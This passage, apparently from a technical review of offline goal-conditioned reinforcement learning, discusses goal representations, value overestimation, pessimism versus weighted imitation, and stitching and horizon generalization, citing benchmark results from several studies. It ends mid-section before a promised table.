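A random code could not help the policy reach a cell that was never a training goal. The codes of any two cells are unrelated, and in 256 dimensions they are all about equally far apart, so the nearest code seen in training could belong to any part of the maze. The policy would have to do whatever it does from that state when given an unknown input. With exact distances, moving the goal by one step changes each distance by at most one if the robot can walk both ways. A new cell therefore gets a vector close to those of its neighbors, so the policy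 has something to interpolate from. Researchers could test this by removing every training goal in one part of the maze and comparing the two codes there.

The researchers' own results also limit the conclusion for familiar goals, because better geometry did help once the network could use it. All the figures above come from policies that join the state and goal vectors end to end. When the policy and value networks instead used cross-attention, which lets the current state select which landmark distances to use, success rose from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with learned distances.

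### How the two results fit together

The maze study changes how the latent goals are arranged but keeps them distinct, while the cube study changes which goals have their own vectors. An agent can cope with poorly arranged vectors for familiar goals and still fail when two of those goals share a vector.

The encoders also take different inputs. The maze encoders receive only the goal. Hyeon and colleagues prove that an encoder of this type can't give two different goals the same latent goal if the values computed from it are exact from every state. If g₁ and g₂ had the same latent goal, the values of reaching them would be equal from every state, including g₁. The value of reaching g₁ from g₁ is 0, so the value of reaching g₂ from g₁ would also be 0, which is possible only if g₁ and g₂ are the same goal. The integer-line failure can occur only with an encoder that also receives the state,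 as HIQL's does.

The proof guarantees less in practice than it may seem to. It requires the correct value at the goal, but recorded data can lack that state entirely if episodes end when the agent reaches the goal. A learned value function is also only approximately right, so the encoder can give two different goals nearly identical representations. For a goal outside the data, training does not enforce the correct value at all.

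Finally, a cube task can have far more goals than antmaze-large. The table for antmaze-large has 736 cells, so a network can learn what each code means separately. If four cubes could each occupy any of 100 cells, with no two in the same one, they would have about 94 million possible arrangements. Most of these would never occur in training, so the encoder would have to represent them in relation to familiar ones.

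### Three remedies

Training the encoder through the policy addresses action sufficiency directly. Hyeon and colleagues prove that the action gap is at most the amount by which the policy's prediction loss exceeds its lowest possible value. This guarantee holds on average over the training distribution and assumes the recorded actions are close to optimal. Training this way could even encourage aliasing for new requests. If blue cubes always went to the round tray in training, the encoder could help predict those actions without recording which tray the user wants for a blue cube.

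Dual representations use an encoder that is independent of the state and trained on distances. Park and colleagues prove that the exact version contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also prove that two noisy observations of the same underlying state get the same vector, and this merging is harmless. The result is consistent with the proof that goal-only encoders must keep all goals apart, because that proof applies when a goal is reached only if the state matches it exactly. Here, any observation of the same underlying state counts as reaching the goal.

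The first experiment tested a representation based on exact distances in Lights Out, a puzzle in which each button also switches its neighbors. The agent learned much faster with this representation than with the raw board, although both distinguish every board. However, the experiment used the new representation for both the current state and the goal, and the maze results suggest that using it for the current state could account for much of the gain.

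Encoders can also take the current state as an input. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dual representation and adjusts it with cross-attention, so the same goal can have different vectors in different states. The table gives success rates in percent, all with the same base algorithm.

| Task | Raw goal | Dual | Dual adjusted to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16 | 28 | 82 |
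| Humanoid, large maze | 3 | 3 | 62 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball | 47 | 31 | 58 |
| Two cubes | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Household scene | 46 | 72 | 59 |
| 16-button puzzle | 14 | 23 | 14 |
| 16-button puzzle, from images | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The maze gains may have little to do with keeping goals apart. The method feeds state information into the network in a new way, and its 82% is close to the 84% that Sakib and colleagues got by adding position features to the state. They also found that cross-attention added 23.2 points on its own but only 8.9 when the state already had a position code, so the two changes seem to help in much the same way.

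Lei and colleagues trace part of the drop in success on the two-cube task to a normalization step that erases the length of the latent goal. The step causes aliasing because it merges goals whose vectors differ only in length, even though the dual representation gives them different predicted values. Rescaling in contrastive encoders merges goals in the same way. Moving or removing the normalization raised success from about 35% to 43%, still 17 points below the unadjusted dual representation.

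Agents with a separate goal encoder fail the image puzzle for another reason, because they can't compare the current image with the goal image button by button. The raw-goal agent can do this because it stacks the two images before processing them. When Park and colleagues made the raw-goal agent process the images separately, its score also dropped to zero, so the distance-based training isn't the cause.

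They also tried goals slightly outside the training data by adding random noise to the test goals in three environments. The dual representation was more robust to this noise than raw goals were. But the noisy goals were still close to familiar ones, so this result is weak evidence about regions without any data.

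## Learning values without overrating unseen goals

After the encoder turns a goal into a vector, the agent must still estimate how well each action serves that goal. These estimates tend to be too high. An agent that overrates a goal may take a route that doesn't reach it, and an agent that overrates an action may choose it over a better one.

### How maximizing inflates values

Let Q(s, a, g) be the value of taking action a in state s and pursuing goal g afterwards. To keep the scale simple, let the reward be 1 on arrival, which ends the episode, and 0 before that, so every true value lies between 0 and 1. For a recorded step from s to s′ and a relabeled goal g, temporal-difference learning moves Q(s, a, g) toward the target

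y = 1 if s′ reaches g, and otherwise y = γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g).

The target relies on the network's own estimates for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping makes stitching possible, because a success in one recording can raise the values in another recording that passes through the same state. But it also requires estimates for unrecorded actions. A relabeled trajectory may have been heading for another goal, so the data may not include the action that looks best for g in state s′.

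Taking the maximum turns random errors into overestimates. Suppose ten actions are available in s′ and none of them can reach the goal, so all ten true values are 0. The network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The largest of the ten estimates is then 1.54σ on average. With σ = 0.05, the target is too high by about 0.08. With σ = 0.5, which is more plausible where training data is scarce, it is too high by 0.77. If γ is 0.99, a value of 0.77 would be correct for a goal about 26 steps away, but here the agent can never reach the goal.

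Bootstrapping then passes the error back. Suppose ten states in a row each have ten such actions, with σ = 0.05. The estimates in each state scatter around a target that is already too high, and the maximum adds another 0.08. By the tenth state, the overestimate has reached 0.74. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two steps, in which the maximum selects the optimistic error and bootstrapping spreads it. Offline training does not correct the error.

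Real errors are not independent. If all ten estimates were too high by the same amount, taking the maximum would add no further error, although bootstrapping would still spread the shared error. With continuous actions, the agent can't compare every option, so a policy network learns to output actions with high estimated values. This training also steers the policy toward actions whose values are overestimated.

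### Errors about actions and errors about goals

Even when the goal is familiar, an agent can overestimate the value of an action missing from its training data. The training targets use the highest estimated value among the possible actions, so training spreads the error to earlier states.

Each update uses the same goal in the prediction and the target, so a goal outside the training data never appears in a target. Bootstrapping therefore doesn't directly amplify errors in that goal's value, but training doesn't correct them either. The network extrapolates the value from those of other goals, along with any overestimation in them.

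*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows an error of this second kind in a maze. The learned values were too high for states that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. The algorithm, GCIVL, learns only from recorded steps, so unseen actions can't explain the error. Networks with more suitable built-in structure reduced it.

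The harm from overrating an unseen goal depends on whether the error differs between actions. If the network overrates every action for a goal by the same amount, the actions' ranking stays correct and the agent may still reach the goal. That error would still mislead a planner that compares subgoals, or a rule that decides whether to attempt the goal. If the error differs between actions, the agent may choose the wrong one. Most remedies were designed for unseen actions and affect unseen goals indirectly.

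### Pessimism

A pessimistic method lowers the values of actions that the data doesn't support. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best-known version, CQL. With goals added, its loss is

L = L_TD + α ( E_μ[ Q(s, a, g) ] − E_data[ Q(s, a, g) ] ),

where L_TD is the usual squared error against the target y. The distribution μ favors actions with high current estimates, so the penalty pushes down the peaks, while the last term pushes up the recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength. The paper proves that the learned values are a lower bound on the policy's true value, under conditions that include slow changes to the policy.

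The bound can be loose. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the gap is the Pearson χ² divergence between the learned policy and the behavior in the data, ignoring approximation error. For a policy that always takes one action, this divergence is 1 if that action makes up half the actions in the data and 9 if it makes up a tenth. CQL's performance on two simulated walking robots also fell as the share of random data rose.

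Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Models*, applied pessimism to robots that receive their goals as images. They read Q as the probability of reaching the goal. Relabeling supplies only successes, so they added artificial failures: unless the data shows that an action leads to g, they assume that it ends somewhere else, and its value should be 0. The loss is

L = ( Q(s, a, g) − y )² + E[ Q(s, ã, g)² ],

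where ã is an unrecorded action, drawn with probability proportional to exp(Q) so that the most overrated actions come up most often. In this version, y averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum.

They also drew goals from other trajectories. If a recorded segment does not end at the goal, the reward for its last step is the current Q estimate for that goal. Evidence from another trajectory can then inform the segment's value. Without such evidence, the penalty gradually lowers the value. In their experiments, ordinary relabeling without such a penalty generally failed offline.

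### In-sample learning

In-sample methods avoid the question of unseen actions by never evaluating one. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, trains a second function V(s, g) on recorded actions only, with the expectile loss

ℓ(u) = |κ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g).

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With κ = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. V therefore settles near the value of the better recorded actions. If half of the recorded actions are worth 1 and half are worth 0, V is 0.9, and as κ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The target for Q then uses γV(s′, g) in place of the maximum over all actions.

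*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* distinguishes two goal-conditioned versions, both now common baselines. GCIQL learns both Q and V, while GCIVL learns only V, with u = r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g). *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GCIVL and can make its value estimates somewhat more pessimistic by training several value networks and taking the lowest estimate.

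The version without Q can overestimate values when outcomes are random, because it doesn't separate the effect of a good action from that of luck. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent next to the goal one time in three and into a dead end otherwise. If the two outcomes are worth 1 and 0, the true value of entering is 0.33. With κ = 0.9, the expectile loss gives 0.82. A separate Q function can first average over the outcomes of the same action, which gives 0.33.

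*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure a path mirage and studies it in mazes with such teleporters. Its planner uses states where the recorded futures diverge as waypoints, but rejects them if any recorded branch from them ends where the goal is out of reach. This rule keeps the agent away from the teleporter, but it would also reject a shortcut with a 1% risk of a dead end.

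Relabeling can create the same bias without an expectile. *GTRL* (2026) notes that hindsight relabeling is unbiased only if the dynamics are deterministic. When goals are drawn from each trajectory's own future, only runs that took the teleporter's good exit supply goals beside it. *VPFlow* (2026) drops bootstrapping and trains the value directly on the recorded number of steps d to the relabeled goal, so the target is γ^d in the reward scheme used here. No maximum inflates the value, but every example is a success, so the teleporter would look nearly certain to work.

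### Weighted imitation

A policy can also learn by copying recorded actions and giving the better ones more weight. It maximizes

E[ w(s, a, g) log π(a | s, g) ], with w = exp( β A(s, a, g) ),

where the advantage A = r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g) measures how much better the recorded step turned out than expected. With β = 2, an action whose advantage is higher by 0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight. The value function only sorts actions that someone actually took, so an inflated value for an untried action can't make the policy output it directly.

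At run time, the policy responds to an unseen goal by extrapolating from the recorded actions, without using the value function. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, such as the one built by Chebotar and colleagues, depends directly on the extrapolated values.

In-sample value learning is often followed by weighted imitation. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, from October 2026, lists this combination as one of the standard recipes. The main alternative trains the policy to maximize Q, with an imitation penalty that keeps it close to the data.

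### GOAT: the semicircle task and the theory

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared these methods on unseen goals and concluded that weighted imitation generalizes better than pessimism. Their first test used the moving point that trained mostly in the upper half of a circle. The table gives success rates in percent for goals around the whole circle, first at radius 10, then at radius 20. "HER" stands for hindsight relabeling, DDPG is a standard algorithm that maximizes Q with no safeguard, and WGCSL is an earlier form of weighted imitation.

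| Training data | DDPG+HER | CQL+HER | Plain imitation | WGCSL | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean expert trajectories | 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 | 67 / 45 | 82 / 40 | 86 / 48 |
| 10 noisy trajectories | 0 / 0 | 52 / 16 | 29 / 6 | 94 / 53 | 94 / 69 |
| 50 noisy trajectories | 60 / 16 | 84 / 75 | 57 / 10 | 96 / 81 | 100 / 92 |

With clean expert data, the CQL agent's paths stayed in the upper half. More data with wider coverage largely solved the problem.

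The theory compares the agent's policy π with an expert policy and limits how much less π earns on the state-goal pairs used for testing. With high probability, this loss is at most

2R / (1 − γ)² × ( imitation loss + expert gap + distribution shift + sampling term ),

where R is the largest reward. Each term suggests a technique:

- The imitation loss measures how far π is from the weighted behavior it copies. Weighted imitation reduces it.
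- The expert gap measures how far that weighted behavior is from the true expert. Weighting by advantage and discarding poor actions can narrow it.
- The distribution shift measures the difference between the training and test pairs. Without knowledge of the test pairs, the best protection against the worst case is to weight the training pairs toward a uniform distribution.
- The sampling term is √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, m the number of samples and δ the probability that the bound fails. Relabeling increases m.

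The bound is more useful as a source of ideas than as a guarantee. The experiments use γ = 0.98 and a maximum reward of 1, so no policy can lose more than 50 in value, but the factor in front of the bound is 5,000. If the test pairs have zero probability in training, reweighting can't add them, and the shift term alone is 2, which makes the bound at least 10,000.

GOAT, the method built on this analysis, multiplies three weights for each recorded action. The advantage weight grows exponentially with the action's advantage, with β = 2 and a cap of 10. The selection weight cuts an action's influence to 5% if its advantage is below a threshold, which on most tasks rises during training to the 80th percentile. The uncertainty weight ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is higher for state-goal pairs whose value estimates vary more across five separately initialized networks. The researchers found that these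 pairs tend to be harder to imitate and to have a greater distance between state and goal.

### The benchmark and what each part of GOAT added

The benchmark has nine groups of simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches, pushes, slides or lifts, or a robot hand brings its fingers together. Each group has one familiar setting, and the groups have 17 unseen settings in total, such as starting positions or targets on the other side of the table. The researchers collected data with a trained online agent, added noise and random actions, and kept only trajectories whose achieved goals stayed in the familiar region. They tested each agent on 200 goals per setting and averaged the results over five training runs.

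| Method | Type | Familiar | Unseen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG+HER | No safeguard | 44.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| CQL+HER | Pessimism | 68.7 | 46.5 | 22.2 |
| MSG+HER | Pessimism from several networks | 68.5 | 43.1 | 25.4 |
| Plain imitation | No weights or relabeling | 59.5 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation without relabeling | 83.3 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| IQL+HER | In-sample values, weighted imitation | 89.3 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
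| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1 | 62.1 | 26.0 |
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3 | 67.9 | 22.4 |
| GOAT with expectile loss | Weighted imitation | 91.2 | 70.9 | 20.3 |

GOAT or its expectile version scored highest overall. GOAT led CQL+HER by an average of 21.6 points on familiar goals and 21.4 on unseen ones, so CQL+HER's average score fell no more than GOAT's when the goals changed. CQL+HER was already behind on familiar goals, where it nearly failed on the hand task.

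The gap between CQL+HER and GOAT varies by task. In the picking task with new sides of the table, CQL+HER succeeded in 82% to 86% of trials, not far behind GOAT's 88% to 94%. When the targets were higher than any in training, CQL+HER's success rate fell from 100% to 45%, while GOAT's fell from 100% to 72%. The larger drop for CQL+HER fits the idea that pessimism keeps the agent inside the familiar region.

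The researchers also built GOAT up from plain imitation, adding one part at a time.

| Added part | Success on unseen goals | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.7 | |
| Hindsight relabeling | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Advantage weights | 53.1 | 24.3 |
| Selection of good actions | 62.1 | 9.0 |
| Five value networks | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| Uncertainty weights | 67.9 | 4.5 |
| Expectile loss | 70.9 | 3.0 |

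About two thirds of the improvement came from using values to favor good actions. The uncertainty weights, which are justified in theory as protection against distribution shift, added much less. Each part was added on top of the earlier ones, so its measured gain depends on the order in which they were added.

The form of the value function also mattered. Replacing GOAT's Q functions with V functions lowered success from 67.9% to 51.4% on unseen goals but only from 90.3% to 87.8% on familiar ones, so tests on familiar goals alone would have shown little effect.

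### Does pessimism block generalization?

Yang and colleagues base their claim that pessimism is harmful on their experiments and on earlier theoretical work. The bound does not show this, because it has no term that measures pessimism. It assumes an expert policy that generalizes to the test pairs, and it limits any policy's loss relative to that expert, whether or not the policy is pessimistic.

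Their experiments also provide evidence for the penalty. DDPG+HER is CQL+HER without the penalty (α = 0), and adding it roughly doubled success on unseen goals, from 23.7% to 46.5%. In the semicircle task with ten noisy trajectories, success at radius 20 varied with α as follows.

| α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at radius 20 | 0% | 2% | 32% | 16% | 19% | 7% |

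Both too little and too much pessimism hurt performance. MSG, which subtracts a multiple of the disagreement between its networks, showed the effect of too much pessimism on the benchmark. Raising the multiple from 5 to 7 improved success on familiar goals from 68.5% to 69.9% but lowered it on unseen goals from 43.1% to 39.4%.

GOAT's best variant is mildly pessimistic. Its expectile loss uses κ = 0.1 or 0.3 and covers the whole temporal-difference error, including the part that comes from actions the policy proposes, so it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. IQL instead uses a high κ to favor the better recorded actions.

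Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, tested pessimism in forward-backward representations. They found that predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and less varied, although the resulting policies performed poorly. Their value-conservative version applies the CQL penalty to the estimated values F(s, a, z) · z, with task vectors z drawn from the whole training distribution:

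α ( E_μ,z[ F(s, a, z) · z ] − E_data,z[ F(s, a, z) · z ] ).

In one maze experiment, researchers deleted every recorded action that moved left. The ordinary agent overestimated the value of these missing actions and reached neither of two goals, while the conservative agent reached both. Both goals were in the data, so the experiment isolates errors about actions.

On 100,000-step samples of exploration data, adding the value penalty raised the average score from 99 to 148. A variant that penalizes the predicted visits to recorded states scored 136. Another variant applied the value penalty only to task vectors computed from recorded states and scored 108, so applying the penalty to a wider range of tasks seems to matter. With the full datasets, the scores were nearly equal, at 256 without the penalty and 267 with it, because more data leaves fewer unseen actions to correct for.

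A later comparison confirmed only part of this. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) ran both agents on three simulated robots with data from four exploration methods. With small samples, the value-conservative agent beat the ordinary one in 9 of 12 combinations. With full datasets, it trailed in 10 of 12, although many of the gaps were within the variation between runs. The researchers reported each method's best score during training, which can hide a later collapse.

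Their own method, BREEZE, combines in-sample values, weighted imitation and more expressive networks. It beat the ordinary agent in 11 of the 12 small-sample combinations. On the walking robot with one dataset, it scored 525, compared with 264 for the ordinary agent and 350 for the value-conservative one. This agrees with the ranking from 2023, but BREEZE changes the networks as well as the loss, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement. Both studies gave the agents new tasks in environments explored in the data, and neither withheld a region of goals.

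Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. In *Generalization in offline RL*, they argue that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount. They study problems with a symmetry, such as an arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the center. Rotating the whole scene does not change the best joint movements. They prove that if the pessimistic values respect the symmetry, and the best action's value stays far enough above the others, an infinitely wide network can act optimally in the new positions however low the values are. They also prove that mild pessimism that breaks the symmetry can do worse than extreme pessimism that respects it.

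They then trained ordinary networks directly on artificial values for four shoulder positions and tested them at others. The scores below are returns, and the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric pessimism, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric pessimism, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

This could explain the semicircle result. The best policy there is the same in every direction, but most of the data lies in the upper half. CQL penalizes whatever is rare in the data, so its pessimism would fall more heavily on downward movements, and the network could carry that bias over to goals in the lower half. Nobody has yet confirmed this by rerunning the semicircle task or the 26-task benchmark with symmetric pessimism.

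Trained fully offline on expert data from a single shoulder position, IQL scored 0.49 in new positions. With poor data, it scored 0.32. Weltevrede and colleagues added a loss that penalizes the policy for giving different outputs for a scene and its rotated copy, which raised the scores to 0.98 with expert data and 0.85 with poor data. Adding rotated copies to the training data instead raised the poor-data score only to 0.61. The added loss requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and the experiments cover one task, with test positions drawn from the same distribution as the training positions.

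The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2023 one. Strong pessimism can keep an agent close to its training data when coverage is uneven, but some protection against overrating actions usually helps on unseen goals too. Weighted imitation has generally done better than pessimism on tasks where the two were compared directly.

### Comparing predicted values with measured success

Training loss can't reveal overrating, because an estimate can match an inflated target perfectly. A designer can check for it by running the agent on goals that were never commanded in training and don't appear in the relabeled data.

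For each pair of start and goal, the designer records the predicted value of the policy's own first action and then runs the policy several times. The right comparison is the average discounted return, since a raw success rate ignores the time taken. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the network predicts 0.60, but the agent reaches the goal in only 4 of 10 trials, after about 50 steps each time. The measured return is 0.4 × 0.605, or 0.24, so the network overrates this goal by 0.36. If the reward is −1 per step instead, a predicted value V corresponds to an arrival time of

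T = log( 1 + (1 − γ)V ) / log γ.

A value of −39.5, for example, predicts arrival in 50 steps.

The designer should compute the gap between predicted value and measured return separately for familiar and held-out goals. A gap on both suggests a general problem, such as overrated actions, whereas a gap only on held-out goals suggests a problem with extrapolating to new goals. Averages within each group can also hide errors, because goals rated too high cancel out those rated too low, so it helps to sort the goals by predicted value and check whether measured returns rise with it. The standard error of a success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points with 200 trials, but it can reach 11 points in a subgroup of 20.

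How to interpret the gap between predicted and achieved returns depends on the training method. CQL is designed to underestimate returns, so even a small gap on held-out goals may be a warning if the agent underestimates familiar ones. An expectile-trained V with a high κ estimates what the better recorded actions can achieve, and the policy may fall short of that even where V is accurate. To tell a bad estimate from a bad policy, the designer can try to reach the same goal another way, for example with a planner or a human operator. If the planner reaches it in the predicted time, the estimate was right and the policy caused the shortfall.

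Some errors can be detected without any trials. In the scheme with a single reward of 1, a prediction above 1 or below 0 must be wrong. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found many impossible values in forward-backward agents, which often predicted a negative number of future visits to a state and sometimes an enormous one. A conservative penalty reduced these errors but did not remove them. Values inside the possible range can be just as wrong. For example, the network gave a value of 0.77 to the unreachable goal, and only a trial would reveal that error.

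## Testing new pairings of start and goal and longer distances

A start and a goal can each occur thousands of times in the training data but never in the same trajectory. A test that withholds only goals doesn't measure how an agent handles such pairs. The start and goal in a withheld pair are often also far apart, so a test has to separate the effect of the new pairing from that of distance.

### A small graph with a missing pair

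Suppose a dataset contains three kinds of one-step recordings: right from A to B, up from A to a dead end D, and right from B to C. At run time, the agent starts at A and must reach C. The recordings cover every step of the route, but none contains both A and C.

Suppose one recording ends with a step from A to B, and another contains a step from B to C. The goal is C, the reward for reaching it is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Temporal-difference learning gives the step from B to C a value of 1, then uses that value to update the step from A to B toward a target of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Monte Carlo learning trains on the return each recording earned. It gives the step from A to B a value of 0 because that recording ended at B.

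| Training method | Right from A, goal C | Up from A, goal C |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | 0.9 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo learning | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation with relabeled goals | No example | No example |

Temporal-difference learning succeeds here only if training sometimes pairs a step from A with the goal C. Relabeling with future states never produces this pairing, so training also needs random goals from other trajectories. With a network instead of a table, an agent trained with any of the three methods might still choose correctly by generalizing.

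Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, explain why imitation isn't guaranteed to work for new pairings of start and goal. In their example, one policy travels from state 1 through 3 to 4, and another from 2 through 3 to 5. A single policy that imitates both, ignoring goals, can go from state 3 to either 4 or 5, so it sometimes travels from 2 to 4. It visits each state as often as the two original policies do on average, but starting at 2 and ending at 4 has zero probability in their data. Supervised learning theory covers new samples from the training distribution, and even an infinite number of those would never include this pair.

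Ghugare and colleagues tested imitation in mazes, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that it fails. They trained two imitation methods, one with a Transformer and one with a simpler network, and both did poorly on pairs of start and goal that were missing from the training data. Ten times as much data barely helped the Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

Some successes came from shortcuts. In a five-state graph, the Transformer reached the new goal in 3 of 10 runs because it had learned to go up from the start state regardless of the goal. In the other seven runs, it had learned to go right when given that goal, regardless of the state. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct first action depended on the goal, all ten runs failed.

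### Quasimetrics and planning invariance

Myers and colleagues study distance, using a function d(s, g) that measures how far g is from s. It is a quasimetric if d(s, s) = 0, all other distances are positive, and

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for every state w.

This triangle inequality means a detour through w can't be shorter than the direct distance. A quasimetric, unlike an ordinary metric, can give different distances in the two directions, as when climbing a hill takes longer than descending it.

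A planner can use d to choose a waypoint w that minimizes d(s, w) + d(w, g). A policy is planning-invariant if it acts the same way toward the goal as toward that waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

Such a policy gains nothing from a planner that feeds it waypoints. Planning invariance also leads to horizon generalization, in which optimal behavior at short range implies optimal behavior at any range. Suppose that the world is deterministic, d is the true number of steps, and the policy is optimal for every pair less than 10 steps apart. The argument for a goal 18 steps away is as follows:

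1. A shortest path to the goal passes through a waypoint 9 steps away.
2. The policy acts optimally toward this waypoint, because it is less than 10 steps away.
3. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action when it receives the distant goal.
4. The waypoint is on a shortest path, so this action also brings the agent one step closer to the goal.
5. The agent repeats the argument from its new state until it arrives.

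The same reasoning covers every pair less than 20 steps apart. With 20 as the new starting range, it covers pairs less than 40 steps apart, then 80, and so on. The paper extends the proof to random dynamics by replacing single waypoints with distributions over states.

A network built to satisfy the triangle inequality doesn't automatically meet these conditions. Suppose it learns every distance below 10 correctly and outputs 10 for all longer ones. The result is still a quasimetric, but the output for a goal 30 steps away stays at 10 whichever way the agent moves. So training also has to increase the predicted distances between faraway states.

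The proof also requires that the policy can reliably reach nearby goals from any starting point. A policy that ignores its goal and acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant, but it can't do this.

### How far the generalization extends

In practice, errors accumulate with distance. Myers and colleagues measure this with η, the fraction of the success rate that remains each time the distance doubles. If success is certain up to some distance and then falls by this factor at each doubling, the sum of success rates over all distances is infinite when η is 0.5 or more. But an infinite sum doesn't mean the agent is reliable at any particular long distance. After five doublings, the success rate is 33% with η = 0.8 and 3% with η = 0.5.

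The researchers measured horizon generalization (η) in a small maze after training on short random walks. One version used a table of distances, initially set to the average travel times in the data. Only 14% of start-goal pairs had any trajectory between them. Repeatedly replacing each distance with the shortest available sum of two others, until nothing changed, gave near-perfect horizon generalization.

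With neural networks, a contrastive agent with a built-in quasimetric had an η of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for contrastive agents that used the straight-line distance between vectors. Agents that benefited less from a planner also generalized better to long distances, as the theory predicts.

A simulated four-legged robot trained on goals at most 10 meters away reached some goals farther away, but no method generalized perfectly. The 10-meter limit applied only to the starts and goals that the researchers set, so a robot that went past its goal could have produced pairs more than 10 meters apart for contrastive training.

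### Is temporal-difference learning necessary?

The small graph suggests that only temporal-difference learning can stitch. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this with networks and found that the answer depends on the kind of test. They distinguish three:

- **No stitching:** training includes complete trajectories between similar starts and goals, and only the particular test pair is new.
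- **Exact stitching:** one recording ends at a waypoint where another begins, as at B in the small graph.
- **Generalized stitching:** the recordings don't share a waypoint, so the agent has to treat two different states as similar enough to connect.

They also call a test closed if the agent can solve it without leaving the states in the training data, and open if a typical solution passes through new states.

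The agents move boxes around a grid without walls by picking them up and putting them down. In the Quarters test, agents train on moving all the boxes from one quarter of a 6-by-6 grid to an adjacent quarter, and are then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In the Few-to-Many test, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do during testing. Each agent collected 500 million transitions online, and the results combine five training runs.

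In Quarters, a temporal-difference version of DQN was nearly perfect on both training and test tasks with one box. Two Monte Carlo methods, one of them contrastive, did much worse on test tasks than on training tasks even with one box. But the temporal-difference agent also got worse as boxes were added, and its test success was 0% with four boxes.

Stitching may not be the only cause of that failure. An agent can carry one box to the final quarter while others are still in the intermediate quarter, an arrangement that never appeared in training. The researchers saw more of these failures as the number of boxes grew.

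In Few-to-Many, by contrast, agents trained on moving two boxes and were then tested on moving three, and most methods of both kinds did almost as well on the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which the researchers think explored too little. Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method. A quasimetric network made results worse, perhaps because every move in this grid is reversible and takes equally long in both directions.

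This is evidence that networks can stitch without temporal-difference learning, but Few-to-Many is a mild test. Once the agent has placed one of the three boxes, the rest of the task is an ordinary training task. The setup also controls only where the boxes start, so an agent exploring during training could pick up the box already on its target and end up moving all three. Relabeling would then turn that experience into a training pair. A count of such pairs would make the results easier to interpret.

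### Changing the goal representation

Two recent methods add a training objective to imitation learning that gives a distant goal a latent goal similar to that of a waypoint along the way. A policy that has learned to reach the waypoint should then take the right first steps toward the distant goal. This is planning invariance at the level of the encoder. The objective merges the two goals by design, which is harmless only while both need the same action.

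Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, use a contrastive objective that pairs each state with a later one from the same trajectory. The paper bounds the extra error on tasks α times as long as the training tasks by

(α − 1) / 2α for α up to 2, and (2α − 3) / 2α beyond that.

The error is the average squared difference from the expert's action, with actions scaled between 0 and 1. The bound on the extra error is 0.25 at twice the length and 0.63 at four times the length, and it approaches 1, the largest possible error, as the length grows. The bound also assumes that the policy already acts by averaging over likely waypoints, which is much of what the method is supposed to achieve.

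The robot experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers gave a real robot arm goal images for sequences of familiar steps that never occurred together in training. On tasks where one step depended on another, such as opening a drawer before taking something out, the arm succeeded in 43% of trials, compared with 20% for the best alternative method. With language instructions, the success rates were 60% and 33%.

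*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) introduces BYOL-γ, which predicts the vector of a future state from the current state's vector and the action. It draws the future state using the geometric distribution used in relabeling. A second predictor works backward in time. BYOL-γ uses no negative examples, so it doesn't push apart states that an agent could connect only by stitching. The imitation loss helps prevent the encoder from giving every state the same vector.

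The researchers compared these objectives on OGBench datasets whose recordings span at most four maze cells, while the test tasks are longer. The table gives success rates in percent. TD-SR is a temporal-difference objective closely related to forward-backward representations.

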